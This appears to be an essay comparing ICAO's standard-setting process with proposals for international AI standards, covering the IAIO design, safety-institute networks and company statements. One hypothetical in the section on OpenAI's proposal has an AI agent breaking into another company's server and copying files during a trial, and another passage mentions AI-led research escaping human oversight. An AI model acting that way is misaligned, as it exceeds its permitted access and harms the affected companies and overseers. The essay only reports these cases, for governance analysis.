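# What ICAO's record on new technology implies for international AI standards

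## How ICAO makes a standard

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets worldwide rules for civil aviation. It has 193 member states and is based in Montreal. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) recounts that during 2023, people debating international governance of artificial intelligence began to cite ICAO as a possible model, along with the international bodies for nuclear power, climate science and banking. How far the comparison holds depends on what ICAO does, and its role is much narrower than the phrase "global aviation regulator" suggests.

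States created ICAO through the Convention on International Civil Aviation, or Chicago Convention, which they signed on 7 December 1944. An aircraft that takes off in one country may land in another a few hours later, so the two countries need compatible standards for radios, pilots' licences, certificates of airworthiness and runway markings. The governments also had political concerns, and in the preamble, reprinted in ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000), they expressed the hope that aviation would build friendship between nations and the fear that its abuse could threaten "the general security".

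Article 37 of the Convention gives ICAO the job of adopting common rules on subjects including communications, air traffic control, licensing, airworthiness, weather information and accident investigation. The list ends with a clause covering any other matter that bears on the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. That clause lets ICAO take up technologies nobody foresaw in 1944.

The rules are set out in 19 annexes to the Convention and are of two kinds. A *standard* is a rule that states must follow unless they formally notify ICAO that they depart from it. A *recommended practice* is a rule that states are free to treat as advice. By ICAO's count, there are more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in total. ICAO decides during drafting which kind a rule will be. In late 2025, for example, its technical commission considered a more detailed way of reporting volcanic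 ash. The drafters wanted this to become a standard by November 2030, but the commission recommended that it become only a recommended practice by that date.

### Who decides

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the Assembly, which meets at least once every three years, approves the budget and elects the Council. The Council is the permanent governing body, and it alone adopts standards. It had 36 members for many years, and Gibertini (2026) reported in *ICAO Hosts Air Transport Conference, Elects New Council Members* that it grew to 40 in November 2026. When the Assembly elects the Council, it must give adequate representation to the states that matter most in air transport, those that contribute most to its facilities, and every major region.

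The Air Navigation Commission, which sits below the Council, handles the technical content of 17 of the 19 annexes. Its 19 members are aviation specialists nominated by states and appointed by the Council. Formally, they act independently and do not represent the states that nominated them, according to ICAO's page *Air Navigation Commission*. But the list of commissioners for October 2026 does include nominees of large aviation powers: the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Japan and Brazil.

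Industry also has observers on the Commission, but they cannot vote. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), names eight organisations with observer seats, including IFATCA itself and bodies representing airlines, airports, manufacturers and pilots. The Commission relies on panels of experts in particular disciplines, which do most of the drafting. ICAO's *ANC Technical Panels* explains that these panels work on specific tasks from the Commission's programme.

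### One standard, from proposal to use

Suppose a state proposes a new standard for a piece of cockpit equipment in March 2024. The dates below are illustrative, but their timing follows that of real amendments.

| Date | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Proposal | A state, an industry body or ICAO's own staff |
| 2024 to early 2025 | Drafting | Expert panel |
| Spring 2025 | Preliminary review | Air Navigation Commission |
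| Mid-2025 | Consultation by letter | All member states and international organisations |
| Autumn 2025 | Final review | Air Navigation Commission |
| March 2026 | Adoption | Council, by two-thirds |
| July 2026 | Standard takes effect | Automatic, unless a majority of states has disapproved |
| October 2026 | Deadline for notifying departures | Individual states |
| November 2026 | Standard applies | Individual states |

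The preliminary review determines whether a draft is mature enough to send to governments, and some drafts fail. IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) describes a proposal on what pilots and controllers should do when radio contact is lost. Under questioning, ICAO's staff discovered that the drafters had not properly consulted the panel on flight operations, and the proposal was dropped.

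Another draft in the same session went forward despite a serious objection. It concerned air traffic flow management, which delays or reroutes flights so that they do not overload an airport or a stretch of airspace. The draft definition replaced "traffic volume" with "traffic demand". IFATCA's observer argued that this muddled the concept, since demand can exceed capacity and flow management exists to deal with that. A small group of commissioners and observers rewrote much of the proposal. The Commission then recorded IFATCA's remaining concern in the minutes and sent the draft out for comment. IFATCA raised the point again in its written reply, which it marked "agree with comments".

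ICAO then sends every member a *state letter*, which formally asks for its views. The replies can change a rule in ways that matter to manufacturers. When ICAO recently revised its rules for transponders, which identify an aircraft to radar and to other aircraft, comments from states led it to move the compliance date for newly certified equipment from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2030.

By the time of the final review, though, the substance is close to fixed. The pilots' federation warned members in its journal, InterPilot, that any major change at that stage would mean starting the whole process again (*ICAO SARP Development 101*, 2016). Anyone who wants to shape a standard therefore has to join the panels early and send people who can keep attending. According to the article, the federation had a member on 15 of the Commission's 17 panels for this reason, and tried to send the same pilot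 each time.

### The vote and the three dates

The draft reaches the Council in March 2026. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of Council members, but adopting or amending an annex requires two-thirds under Article 90. That was 24 votes when the Council had 36 members and is 27 with 40.

After the vote, the Council sends the standard to every member state. Under Article 90, states have three months to register disapproval, or longer if the Council chooses. The standard takes effect at the end of that period unless a majority of all member states, 97 of the 193, has disapproved. A state that does not respond is counted as accepting the standard.

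The 2018 overhaul of Annex 15, which covers aeronautical information, shows the timing of each step. The Commission approved its draft report to the Council in January, and the Council adopted the amendment on 9 March. ICAO (2018) then wrote to its members, giving them until 16 July to register disapproval and until 8 October to declare any departures from the new text.

The *adoption date* is the day the Council votes. The *effective date*, July in the example, is when the text becomes settled law. The *applicability date*, November in the example, is when states should be applying it, and the months in between give them time to change their own regulations. The gap can be much longer. The latest amendment on safety management took effect in November 2025 and applies from 26 November 2026. One set of rules on remotely piloted aircraft took effect in July 2024, and the Commission has agreed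 to postpone its applicability date to November 2030.

ICAO says that a proposal typically takes about two years to reach adoption, depending on the nature and priority of the subject. That is a fair description of the formal procedure, but it understates the time between noticing a problem and having a rule about it. The imaginary standard above takes exactly two years to reach adoption, yet does not apply until 32 months after the proposal. The figure also excludes earlier work. InterPilot described an initial phase of panel discussions that can last years before an issue is ready to go into a draft amendment.

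Even so, the procedure is quick by the standards of treaty-making, because under Article 90 amendments to the annexes need no ratification. If they did, ICAO probably could not keep its 12,000 technical provisions up to date. An amendment to the Convention itself needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of all member states. ICAO's 2000 edition of the Convention listed four amendments that the Assembly had adopted but that were not yet in force. These were fairly uncontentious. They would enlarge the Council from 33 members to 36 and the Commission from 15 to 19, and add Arabic and Chinese to the languages in which the Convention's text is authentic.

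### Differences, and what "consensus" means

A state that dislikes a new standard can also decline to follow it. Under Article 38, any state that finds it impracticable to comply, or considers it necessary to have a different rule, must notify ICAO of the *difference* between its practice and the standard. The Council must then pass the notice on to every other state. The article's text, as hosted by the legal database PacLII, allows sixty days from the adoption of an amendment, but ICAO's 2018 letter on Annex 15 gave states seven months.

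A state can depart from a standard without anyone's permission. It decides for itself what is impracticable or necessary, and the Council has no power to reject its notice. But it must tell other states about the departure, because an airline planning a route should be able to find out where local rules differ from the international ones. Reporting departures from recommended practices is voluntary. Annex 4, on aeronautical charts, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, invites states to report them when the information is important for safety.

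An ICAO standard therefore binds states by default, but a state can opt out of individual rules if it does so publicly.

ICAO's voting rules do not require every state to agree to a standard, even though descriptions of ICAO often use the word "consensus". For example, CANSO (2020), the trade body for air traffic control providers, wrote that ICAO works with its member states and with industry "to reach consensus" on standards. The cockpit standard would still have passed in March 2026 if 12 of the 36 Council members had voted against it, and it would still have taken effect if 96 states had then registered disapproval. Most member states never vote on a standard because they have no seat on the Council, but Article 53 lets any state join a discussion that especially affects its interests.

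Consensus at ICAO means broad agreement, built up through the panels, the two reviews and the consultation, so that few disputes remain when the Council meets. IFATCA's liaison officer describes the Council's role as ratifying what the Commission sends it. Governments are probably more willing to accept majority decisions because they have the right to file a difference instead of changing their own rules if they lose a vote. But the same right gives drafters a reason to seek a text that the major aviation states will accept, since a standard would be of little use if all of them filed differences.

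### What ICAO cannot do

ICAO audits its members to see how well they carry out the standards, but it has no authority over airlines, airports or aircraft. According to Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021), ICAO is not a global regulator and cannot close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for a poor safety record. ICAO's public guidance describes putting the standards into practice as "a sovereign regulatory responsibility of state authorities". National regulators certify aircraft and license pilots, and they ground any they think unsafe.

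The Convention's penalties are part of its procedure for settling disputes between states. If two members disagree about what the Convention or an annex requires and cannot settle the matter by negotiation, either can bring it to the Council, whose decision can be appealed. Under Article 87, member states must bar an airline from their airspace if the Council finds that the airline is not complying with a final decision. Under Article 88, the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default, but the suspension does not stop that state's airlines from flying.

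Outside a dispute, the Council's main tool is publicity. It must report breaches of the Convention to the other member states, and to the Assembly if the state responsible does not act within a reasonable time. Stronger pressure has to come from other governments, which can refuse entry to aircraft that do not meet ICAO standards.

### What an AI standard might cover

An AI standard made in this way would need a subject about as definite as a transponder. One candidate is testing for dangerous capabilities in *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Before releasing a new model, a developer would have to check whether it could give real help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, which is among the risks that Microsoft singled out as needing international action. A standard could also require developers to tell a regulator when a model has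 caused serious harm or come close to it, much as aviation's rules provide for the investigation of accidents. It could also cover the security of model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. A rule against theft would not help once a developer has published an *open-weight model*, whose trained weights anyone can download and run, so a standard for those models would have to apply before release.

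## The case for an AI body modelled on ICAO

A government that required safety tests for frontier AI at home would still face risks from models trained in countries that required none. People can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and thieves can copy it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) points out that running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so many more people could use a stolen model than could have built it. Someone could also release a pathogen far from the country whose model helped to design it. And governments that worry about falling behind have a reason to keep their rules light.

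Supporters of an ICAO for AI think aviation has already solved a similar problem without creating a world regulator. States agree on minimum rules, and each state polices its own industry. If a state does this badly, other states can bar its airlines from their markets.

### The 2023 proposals

Two overlapping groups of researchers developed the idea of an AI body modelled on ICAO in the summer of 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that states might create. One would build scientific consensus, another would spread access to AI, and a third would carry out joint safety research. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards and help states adopt them. Its precedents included ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

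Ho and colleagues were less sure how far this organisation should go in checking compliance. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. The organisation could audit each state's regulations, as ICAO does, or it could inspect large data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as the checks became more intrusive.

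Trager and colleagues, who included three of the same researchers, chose the middle option and designed it in detail as the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would cover civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They excluded those systems because they expected arms control to be slower and harder.

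### How the International AI Organization would work

The plan begins with national regulators. Countries with advanced AI industries write their own licensing and liability rules and help other countries build similar agencies. A group of like-minded states then founds the IAIO, which works with the regulators on minimum standards.

Trager and colleagues sketched what the standards might contain. Each state would have to license the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and they suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The state would also have to license the companies that train such models and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report any customer training a frontier model.

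The IAIO would then decide whether each state's system met the standards, a step known as *jurisdictional certification*. To be certified, a state would need both a suitable law and the ability to enforce it. This follows the approach of FATF, which checks countries' legislation and also judges them against 11 outcomes.

Under *conditional market access*, certified states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified ones. In the IAIO's case, the ban would also cover any goods whose supply chains contained uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues wanted importing states to require that any AI involved in developing a product had been trained in a certified jurisdiction. A carmaker in a certified country could therefore lose foreign sales because its engineers had used a model trained in an uncertified one.

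Members could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states. This might be the stronger threat, since a small number of countries dominate the semiconductor supply chain. Certification would not guarantee access to chips, though, because governments could still withhold them for other reasons.

Poorer countries might struggle to pay for a competent AI regulator. If they asked, the IAIO could monitor companies for them, while the countries imposed any penalties. It could also train officials, as ICAO does. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went to help its authorities correct a serious safety problem.

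The founders would not need to wait for all 193 of ICAO's members to agree. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggested in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report, that a few major players could start the scheme and use their trade policies to draw in the rest. Harack's slides from March 2024, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, kept the main parts of the design and listed among its advantages that it does not require a treaty.

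### Why it would certify states and not companies

One argument for the ICAO model is that it allows faster enforcement. If a developer breaks a rule, its national regulator can act at once under national law. The IAEA, by contrast, has to refer a serious violation to the UN Security Council, where the great powers may disagree about what to do.

The other reason is secrecy. International inspectors would need close access to a company's methods to judge whether its systems were safe, and they might take algorithms or training techniques that rivals wanted. Some states might join to obtain these secrets, as states are believed to have done at the IAEA. Under the IAIO, the most sensitive information would normally stay with the company and its government.

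Some secrets could still leak through the standards. To choose a sensible computation threshold, for example, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best training methods had become. Trager and colleagues suggested copying the IAEA's precautions for handling national intelligence, such as non-disclosure agreements and private briefings for the director general, but doubted that these would fully solve the problem.

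Keeping sensitive information within each country also makes certification harder to trust. The less access the IAIO has to a laboratory, the more it depends on what the national regulator chooses to report, and that regulator may want to protect a national champion. A register of advanced chips, which Trager and colleagues proposed as an optional addition, would give the IAIO some independent evidence of what a country's developers could train.

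### Making enforcement a condition of membership

Trade bans are costly for the countries that impose them. Suppose Brazil, Canada and Japan all hold certificates, and an uncertified country offers a cheap and capable model. Each of the three wants the ban to continue, but would do better if the other two enforced it while its own companies bought the model. If they all reason this way, the ban collapses. This collective-action problem weakens many international agreements.

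Harack distinguished two ways of enforcing the IAIO's standards. In the "basic" version, states choose whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries, so the problem remains. In the "strong" version, a state must write the restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. If Brazil then let the cheap model in, it would risk losing its own certificate, and Canada and Japan would have to shut out Brazilian AI products. Enforcement would be automatic, and members would have to act together to avoid it.

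Some evidence supports tying agreements to trade. Trager and colleagues cited a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most international treaties had failed to produce their intended effects, but those with trade provisions were much more likely to succeed. Trager and colleagues also noted that some maritime rules already require states to write enforcement into domestic law.

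The strong version would be harder to launch, because governments would have to commit before they knew whom they might have to punish. It would also be fragile. Trager and colleagues accepted that if a key market left, others might follow, leaving only the basic version or nothing at all. Members seem much more likely to shut out a small economy that broke the rules than to shut out the United States.

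### What aviation lends to the argument

Supporters of an international AI body can cite ICAO as a working example. In Microsoft's 2024 collection, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz credited much of ICAO's success in safety to leaving the details to technical experts, whose setting is less political, though "never entirely apolitical". Their examples include standards for collision-avoidance equipment, flight data recorders and the carriage of lithium batteries.

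The flight recorder is probably the most useful of these precedents for AI. States often investigate crashes together, so they all benefit from recorders that preserve the same information. Governments would benefit similarly from a common format for reporting AI incidents, and they could adopt one without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

Heffernan and Schwartz also described how market access works in practice. In May 2021, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Mexico's safety rating after finding that its oversight of aviation did not meet ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US services but could not add new ones, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The FAA gave Mexico technical help and restored its rating in September 2023.

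However, the FAA, not ICAO, gave Mexico a failing grade and imposed the penalty. The IAIO would issue pass or fail grades itself and, in the strong version, require its members to act on them. It would therefore be more powerful than ICAO, whose record is better evidence for the basic version than for the strong one.

The chapter on ICAO includes no lessons for AI, but Julia Morse drew some elsewhere in the collection. She thought an ICAO or FATF model would suit a situation where the risks were clear but some states were likely to ignore the standards. She suggested starting with a scientific body if states did not yet agree that the risks were serious.

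### Adding a treaty

Jianyun Huang, who researches international law at Sun Yat-sen University, wants a body with more legal force. In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, July 2026), Huang argued that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, should be a treaty organisation with committees of AI safety specialists. The specialists would write the technical standards, as ICAO's panels do, and the treaty would make those standards enforceable.

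Huang recognised that treaties are slow, since the IAEA's statute took years to conclude. States would therefore begin with a framework convention and add protocols with stricter duties as agreement grew. A fund for technology transfer and a shared pool of computing power would give poorer countries a reason to join beyond fear of losing trade.

Huang writes that expert bodies such as ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union "can recommend but cannot compel". That is only partly true of ICAO, a treaty body whose standards bind states by default. The organisation Huang proposes would resemble ICAO more closely than the argument suggests, and the main change would be to make standards harder to escape. Huang left open whether states could still opt out of individual rules, and governments would probably fight hardest over that.

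### What the AI companies asked for

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for more international coordination. Neither named ICAO.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discussed the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. The company said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that it would expect to do so if its competitors verifiably did the same. It offered to help develop ways of verifying a pause but did not propose a permanent organisation. The precedent it used was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an arms-control agreement.

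OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist went further in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), writing that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and make it possible to slow them when necessary. They did not name an existing body as a model. To illustrate how a powerful technology can be made safer, they used cars, with their seatbelts, crash tests and driving licences.

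Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew on aviation that month, but he chose the FAA as his model rather than ICAO. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block unsafe models. It also proposed an international coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that met its standards. This incentive resembles the IAIO's, although political alignment would decide who joined first.

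Altman came closer to the ICAO model on 1 July, when he proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). He cited global aviation safety rules as one precedent, alongside financial standards and the IAEA. At the AI Impact Summit earlier in the year, he had asked only for "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

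The companies' statements are good evidence that leading developers will support some kind of international body, at least in public, but weak evidence that they want one modelled on ICAO. The companies also disagree about China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI would support Chinese membership, whereas Amodei wants tighter controls on chip sales to China.

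### Speed, consensus and enforcement

The case for an ICAO-style body assumes that international standards can keep up with AI, or be written so that they don't have to. Ho and colleagues named slow standard-setting as one of the main challenges. They cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it would fall to about a twentieth in the 32 months that the imaginary cockpit standard took to go from proposal to application. Part of the fall comes from methods that need less computation, so a fixed threshold on training computation would miss increasingly capable models. Ho and colleagues suggested partnering with faster expert bodies, and Trager and colleagues expected to adjust the threshold over time. Either approach would require letting someone change important numbers without a full round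 of consultation.

The assumption about consensus is more modest, because the founders need only agree on minimum standards among themselves. Morse noted that countries have concluded 13 international agreements against particular kinds of terrorism without ever agreeing on a definition of terrorism. States might likewise agree to test whether models can help people make biological weapons while disagreeing about most other risks. But the first members would have to include enough large markets for exclusion to hurt the countries left out. Trager and colleagues thought that the great powers' interests diverged more over AI than over aviation. Ho and colleagues warned that starting with a small group could make it harder to enlist other countries later.

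Supporters have to assume that import bans can be enforced on software, which is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. They must also assume that losing access to foreign markets and chips would hurt the states whose developers pose the greatest risks. The United States and China have large home markets and leading developers. If either decided that exclusion would harm it less than complying, the IAIO would have no stronger penalty to impose.

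## The case for leading states to write the rules first

A few states with strong technical agencies could write standards for frontier AI now and let other states adopt them later. The group would only produce technical documents, such as a common method for testing a model or a common form for reporting an accident, and would not judge other countries. It could start with much less than the International AI Organization, which would need auditors, certificates and trade laws before it could put pressure on anyone.

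### Why start small

To write a good test for dangerous capabilities, a government needs people who have run such tests, and few governments employ any. AI safety institutes are state bodies that study and test advanced models. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, counted only five countries that had one by August 2024: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and Canada. The EU's AI Office did similar work.

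Voluntary global technical standards usually come from two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Their joint committee on AI had 39 participating members in 2024. Each country is represented by a general standards organisation, and Fort judged that most of these lack deep knowledge of AI. They rely on what companies and others in their own countries tell them, so industry may steer the standards.

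Supporters also expect a small group to agree faster and revise its work more often than ISO and IEC, which typically revise a standard every five years. Wide membership also doesn't guarantee that important participants will stay. Critics accused the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, of letting through poor or politically motivated proposals, and some major US companies stopped taking part.

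Finally, supporters think global bodies mostly approve what leading states already do, much as other aviation authorities copy rules from the FAA or its European counterpart. If so, the rest of the world would lose little by letting those states write the rules first.

### OpenAI's September proposal

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asked the US government to lead an effort of this kind. Altman was due to brief the UN Security Council two days later. The document's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more of the work of developing their successors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported that OpenAI warned this could, without care, leave people unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

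OpenAI wants to build on institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, would be the hub and work with national industry bodies. The group would consult academics, independent experts and developers of both open and closed models.

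The standards could cover three subjects. The first is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including the share of a company's research that AI systems carry out on their own. The second is human oversight, in particular which automated research processes should trigger an immediate review by a person. The third is how to classify, track and report incidents, using common severity levels. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks*) that the incident standards should apply both to tests before release and to real-world use.

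Suppose that during a trial in Japan, an AI agent breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Japan's institute might call this a serious incident, while Britain's would have recorded the same event as a failed test. Their annual totals would be impossible to compare. A common scale would make them comparable, though each government would still have to decide what to do about the agent.

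OpenAI deliberately left each government to decide whether to write the standards into its own law. According to Constantin, the standards would not be licences, and developers would not need approval or a review before releasing a model. OpenAI cited aviation and financial stability as fields where countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

The aviation comparison slightly overstates the force of OpenAI's standards. They would bind nobody until a government chose to adopt them, so they would be more like ICAO's recommended practices than its standards.

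Fort notes that policymakers can still make voluntary standards binding by referring to them in regulation. OpenAI wants the United States to have some kind of binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published twelve days before the proposal, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for compulsory national safety rules based on what models can do. He argued that the US needs credible standards at home to lead abroad.

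Lehane also wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* then supported limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Common measurements would help governments set such a limit, but voluntary standards could not make a reluctant country follow it.

### The network that already exists

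Many of the institutes already work together. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dates their network to November 2024 and lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government announced a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and became its coordinator.

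OpenAI's ten countries differ slightly from the Network's ten members. OpenAI included Germany and India, which do not belong to the Network in their own right, and left out the EU. The omission is awkward because the EU's AI Office oversees work on the technical standards that support the AI Act. OpenAI would also put an American agency at the centre of the work, whereas the Network has a British coordinator.

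The Network's new name reflected a shift in emphasis towards the science of testing. In San Diego, members and outside specialists looked for best practices in automated evaluation, in which software gives a model tasks and scores the results. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that a "preliminary consensus" had emerged. Members met again in Seoul in 2026 to discuss the latest work on evaluation with companies and civil society groups.

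The consensus in San Diego is also some evidence that wider groups follow their leaders. According to NIST, it reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing that CAISI had released for public comment. NIST had an interest in emphasizing American influence, but an agency that arrives with a draft probably does shape what everyone else discusses.

The Network is weaker evidence for speed. Its ten members were on fairly good terms, and they reached a preliminary consensus on one kind of testing 13 months after the Network began. The science may have been the main obstacle, in which case a global body would have been slow too. Agreeing on how to run a test also does not settle what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

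### Who should be in the group

Fort compared three possible memberships for a group that sets standards for frontier AI. The first consists of the original signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. The second is built around the US and China. The third, which is the most inclusive, uses the existing ISO and IEC committee.

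| Members | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and testing methods |
| US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| ISO and IEC committee | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

Responsiveness here means how quickly a group can write and revise standards. Legitimacy depends on whether enough of the affected countries and interests take part for people to trust the result. The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements.

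The Seoul group would need the most from the institutes, because most were not set up to write standards and governments would have to give them wider mandates and more staff. Fort hoped other countries would then copy the group's standards, especially if its members made them binding at home.

Fort regarded the United States and China as the leading AI powers and suggested that they might have to negotiate alone, because China might not want to join a forum full of American allies. A deal between them would shut out most of the world, along with companies and civil society, but standards backed by both powers would probably spread anyway. Fort thought the main barrier to a deal was American suspicion of how China behaves in international organisations.

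The ISO and IEC committee would be the easiest to use, since it had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and was working on 35 more. The institutes would mostly advise their national delegations.

Fort recommended using all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. This makes sense for a shared vocabulary, which benefits from many users and does not need to change every few months. Safety thresholds are harder. Fort assigned them to the Seoul group because its members have similar attitudes to risk, but a threshold that only friendly countries accept does nothing about a dangerous model trained elsewhere. Technical experts can measure how much a model helps someone make a weapon, but deciding how much help is too much is partly political, and other governments have less reason to defer to the experts on that.

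### The states left out

The main objection to starting small is that excluded states have little reason to follow rules they did not write. Fort expected resistance to the Seoul group, above all from China, which might see the process as illegitimate. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, Yildirim (2026) asked in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* whether Beijing would trust the United States to define global standards.

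China has some grounds to doubt that CAISI is a neutral hub. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network, as well as for rigorous measurement. Other countries' agencies presumably do the same for their own governments, but an agency with that job will struggle to persuade China that it is neutral.

China can also look for support elsewhere. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) described a diplomatic campaign that included a UN meeting on 5 May. If the leading group ignored poorer countries, China could offer them its own standards and a place in the World AI Cooperation Organization. Developers might then face two sets of rules, neither of them global.

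States without a seat on ICAO's Council can still comment, disapprove and file differences. States outside a small group writing AI standards would have none of these rights unless the group's founders granted them. They could ignore a voluntary standard, but then it would not work worldwide.

Even states inside the group might depend heavily on its leader. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (October 2026) examined what he called a de facto licensing system for AI models in the United States. The Trump administration had not published the framework behind it, and it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Japan's institute could help write a test but be unable to run it on the American models that mattered most.

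The objection is weaker when a standard is easy to follow, such as a common format for incident reports. A country would be much less willing to hold back its most capable model because of a threshold its rivals had chosen.

### Leaving room for others to join

Supporters reply that a small group can be designed to expand. Fort suggested that the Seoul signatories could later submit their standards to ISO and IEC, whose wider membership would make them international. Altman's proposed forum would offer access to AI to attract members. He presented this partly as a way to spread the benefits, and SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that everyone should "determine for themselves how best to use it".

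Access would give outsiders a reason to adopt the rules but no say in them. That incentive would weaken if another country offered comparable models on easier terms. A group serious about expanding would probably have to let new members reopen the early standards, and the founders would lose some of the speed and control that made a small group attractive.

OpenAI has not been consistent about how far the group should expand. Its *Keeping America out in front on AI* favoured cooperation among "democracies and like-minded nations". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), the US-led body that OpenAI backed in May would have included China. The ten countries that OpenAI named in September did not include China.

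Incident reporting looks like the best place to test whether a small group can grow. Curi reported that, on the weekend before OpenAI's proposal, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that posed a national security risk. They would need to agree on which incidents qualified, and a common severity scale could help. Fort also thought that incident response plans would suit the United States and China. If the ten institutes finished the scale first, China would have to accept a text written under American leadership or ask to start again. Including China in the drafting seems worthwhile for this subject, even if it takes longer.

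## The case that aviation is the wrong comparison

Some people want an ICAO for AI and others want a small group of leading states to write the rules, but both cite aviation as a precedent. Sceptics of the comparison think that ICAO succeeded because of what aircraft are like, and that AI is too different for the same approach to work.

### The argument in steps

The sceptical case has three premises:

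1. ICAO works because aircraft are few and easy to see, regulators certify them one type at a time, and the firms that build and fly them all lose business after a crash.
2. Frontier AI is different. People can copy a model as software and use it for almost anything, armies want it, and rival companies build it without shared safety habits.
3. An institution that depends on particular conditions will probably fail where they are missing.

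The conclusion is that ICAO's success gives little reason to expect a similar body to work for AI.

None of the premises is about speed. Even if an AI body could cut the 32 months for the hypothetical cockpit standard to three, a sceptic would still object that the body had nothing stable to certify and no reliable way to tell who was breaking its rules.

The third premise is less secure than it looks, because different conditions support different parts of the aviation system. States can refuse entry to an unsafe airline because they can see its aircraft arrive. Engineers can write a precise standard for transponders because every transponder does much the same job. Airlines have a reason to share safety information because a rival's crash may frighten their own passengers. If AI lacks one of these conditions, the part of the system that relies on it will probably not work for AI, but the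 other parts might.

Rivalry between countries is a separate problem. Fortune (2026) reported in August that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, had attacked the idea of an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and said the US would fall behind China, which "will not adopt the same constraints". This is mainly an objection to the US regulating alone. An ICAO for AI would put the US at that disadvantage only if China stayed out or cheated.

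### Critics of the aviation comparison itself

Few writers make the whole case against the aviation comparison, but several make parts of it. The most detailed criticism concerns certification. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

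To show that an aircraft's control system is safe, the manufacturer's engineers break that claim into smaller ones about components and operating conditions, and support each with tests, design checks or proofs. They can do this because they wrote the specification and know how the parts tend to fail. Once the regulator accepts the argument, it stays largely valid until someone changes the design.

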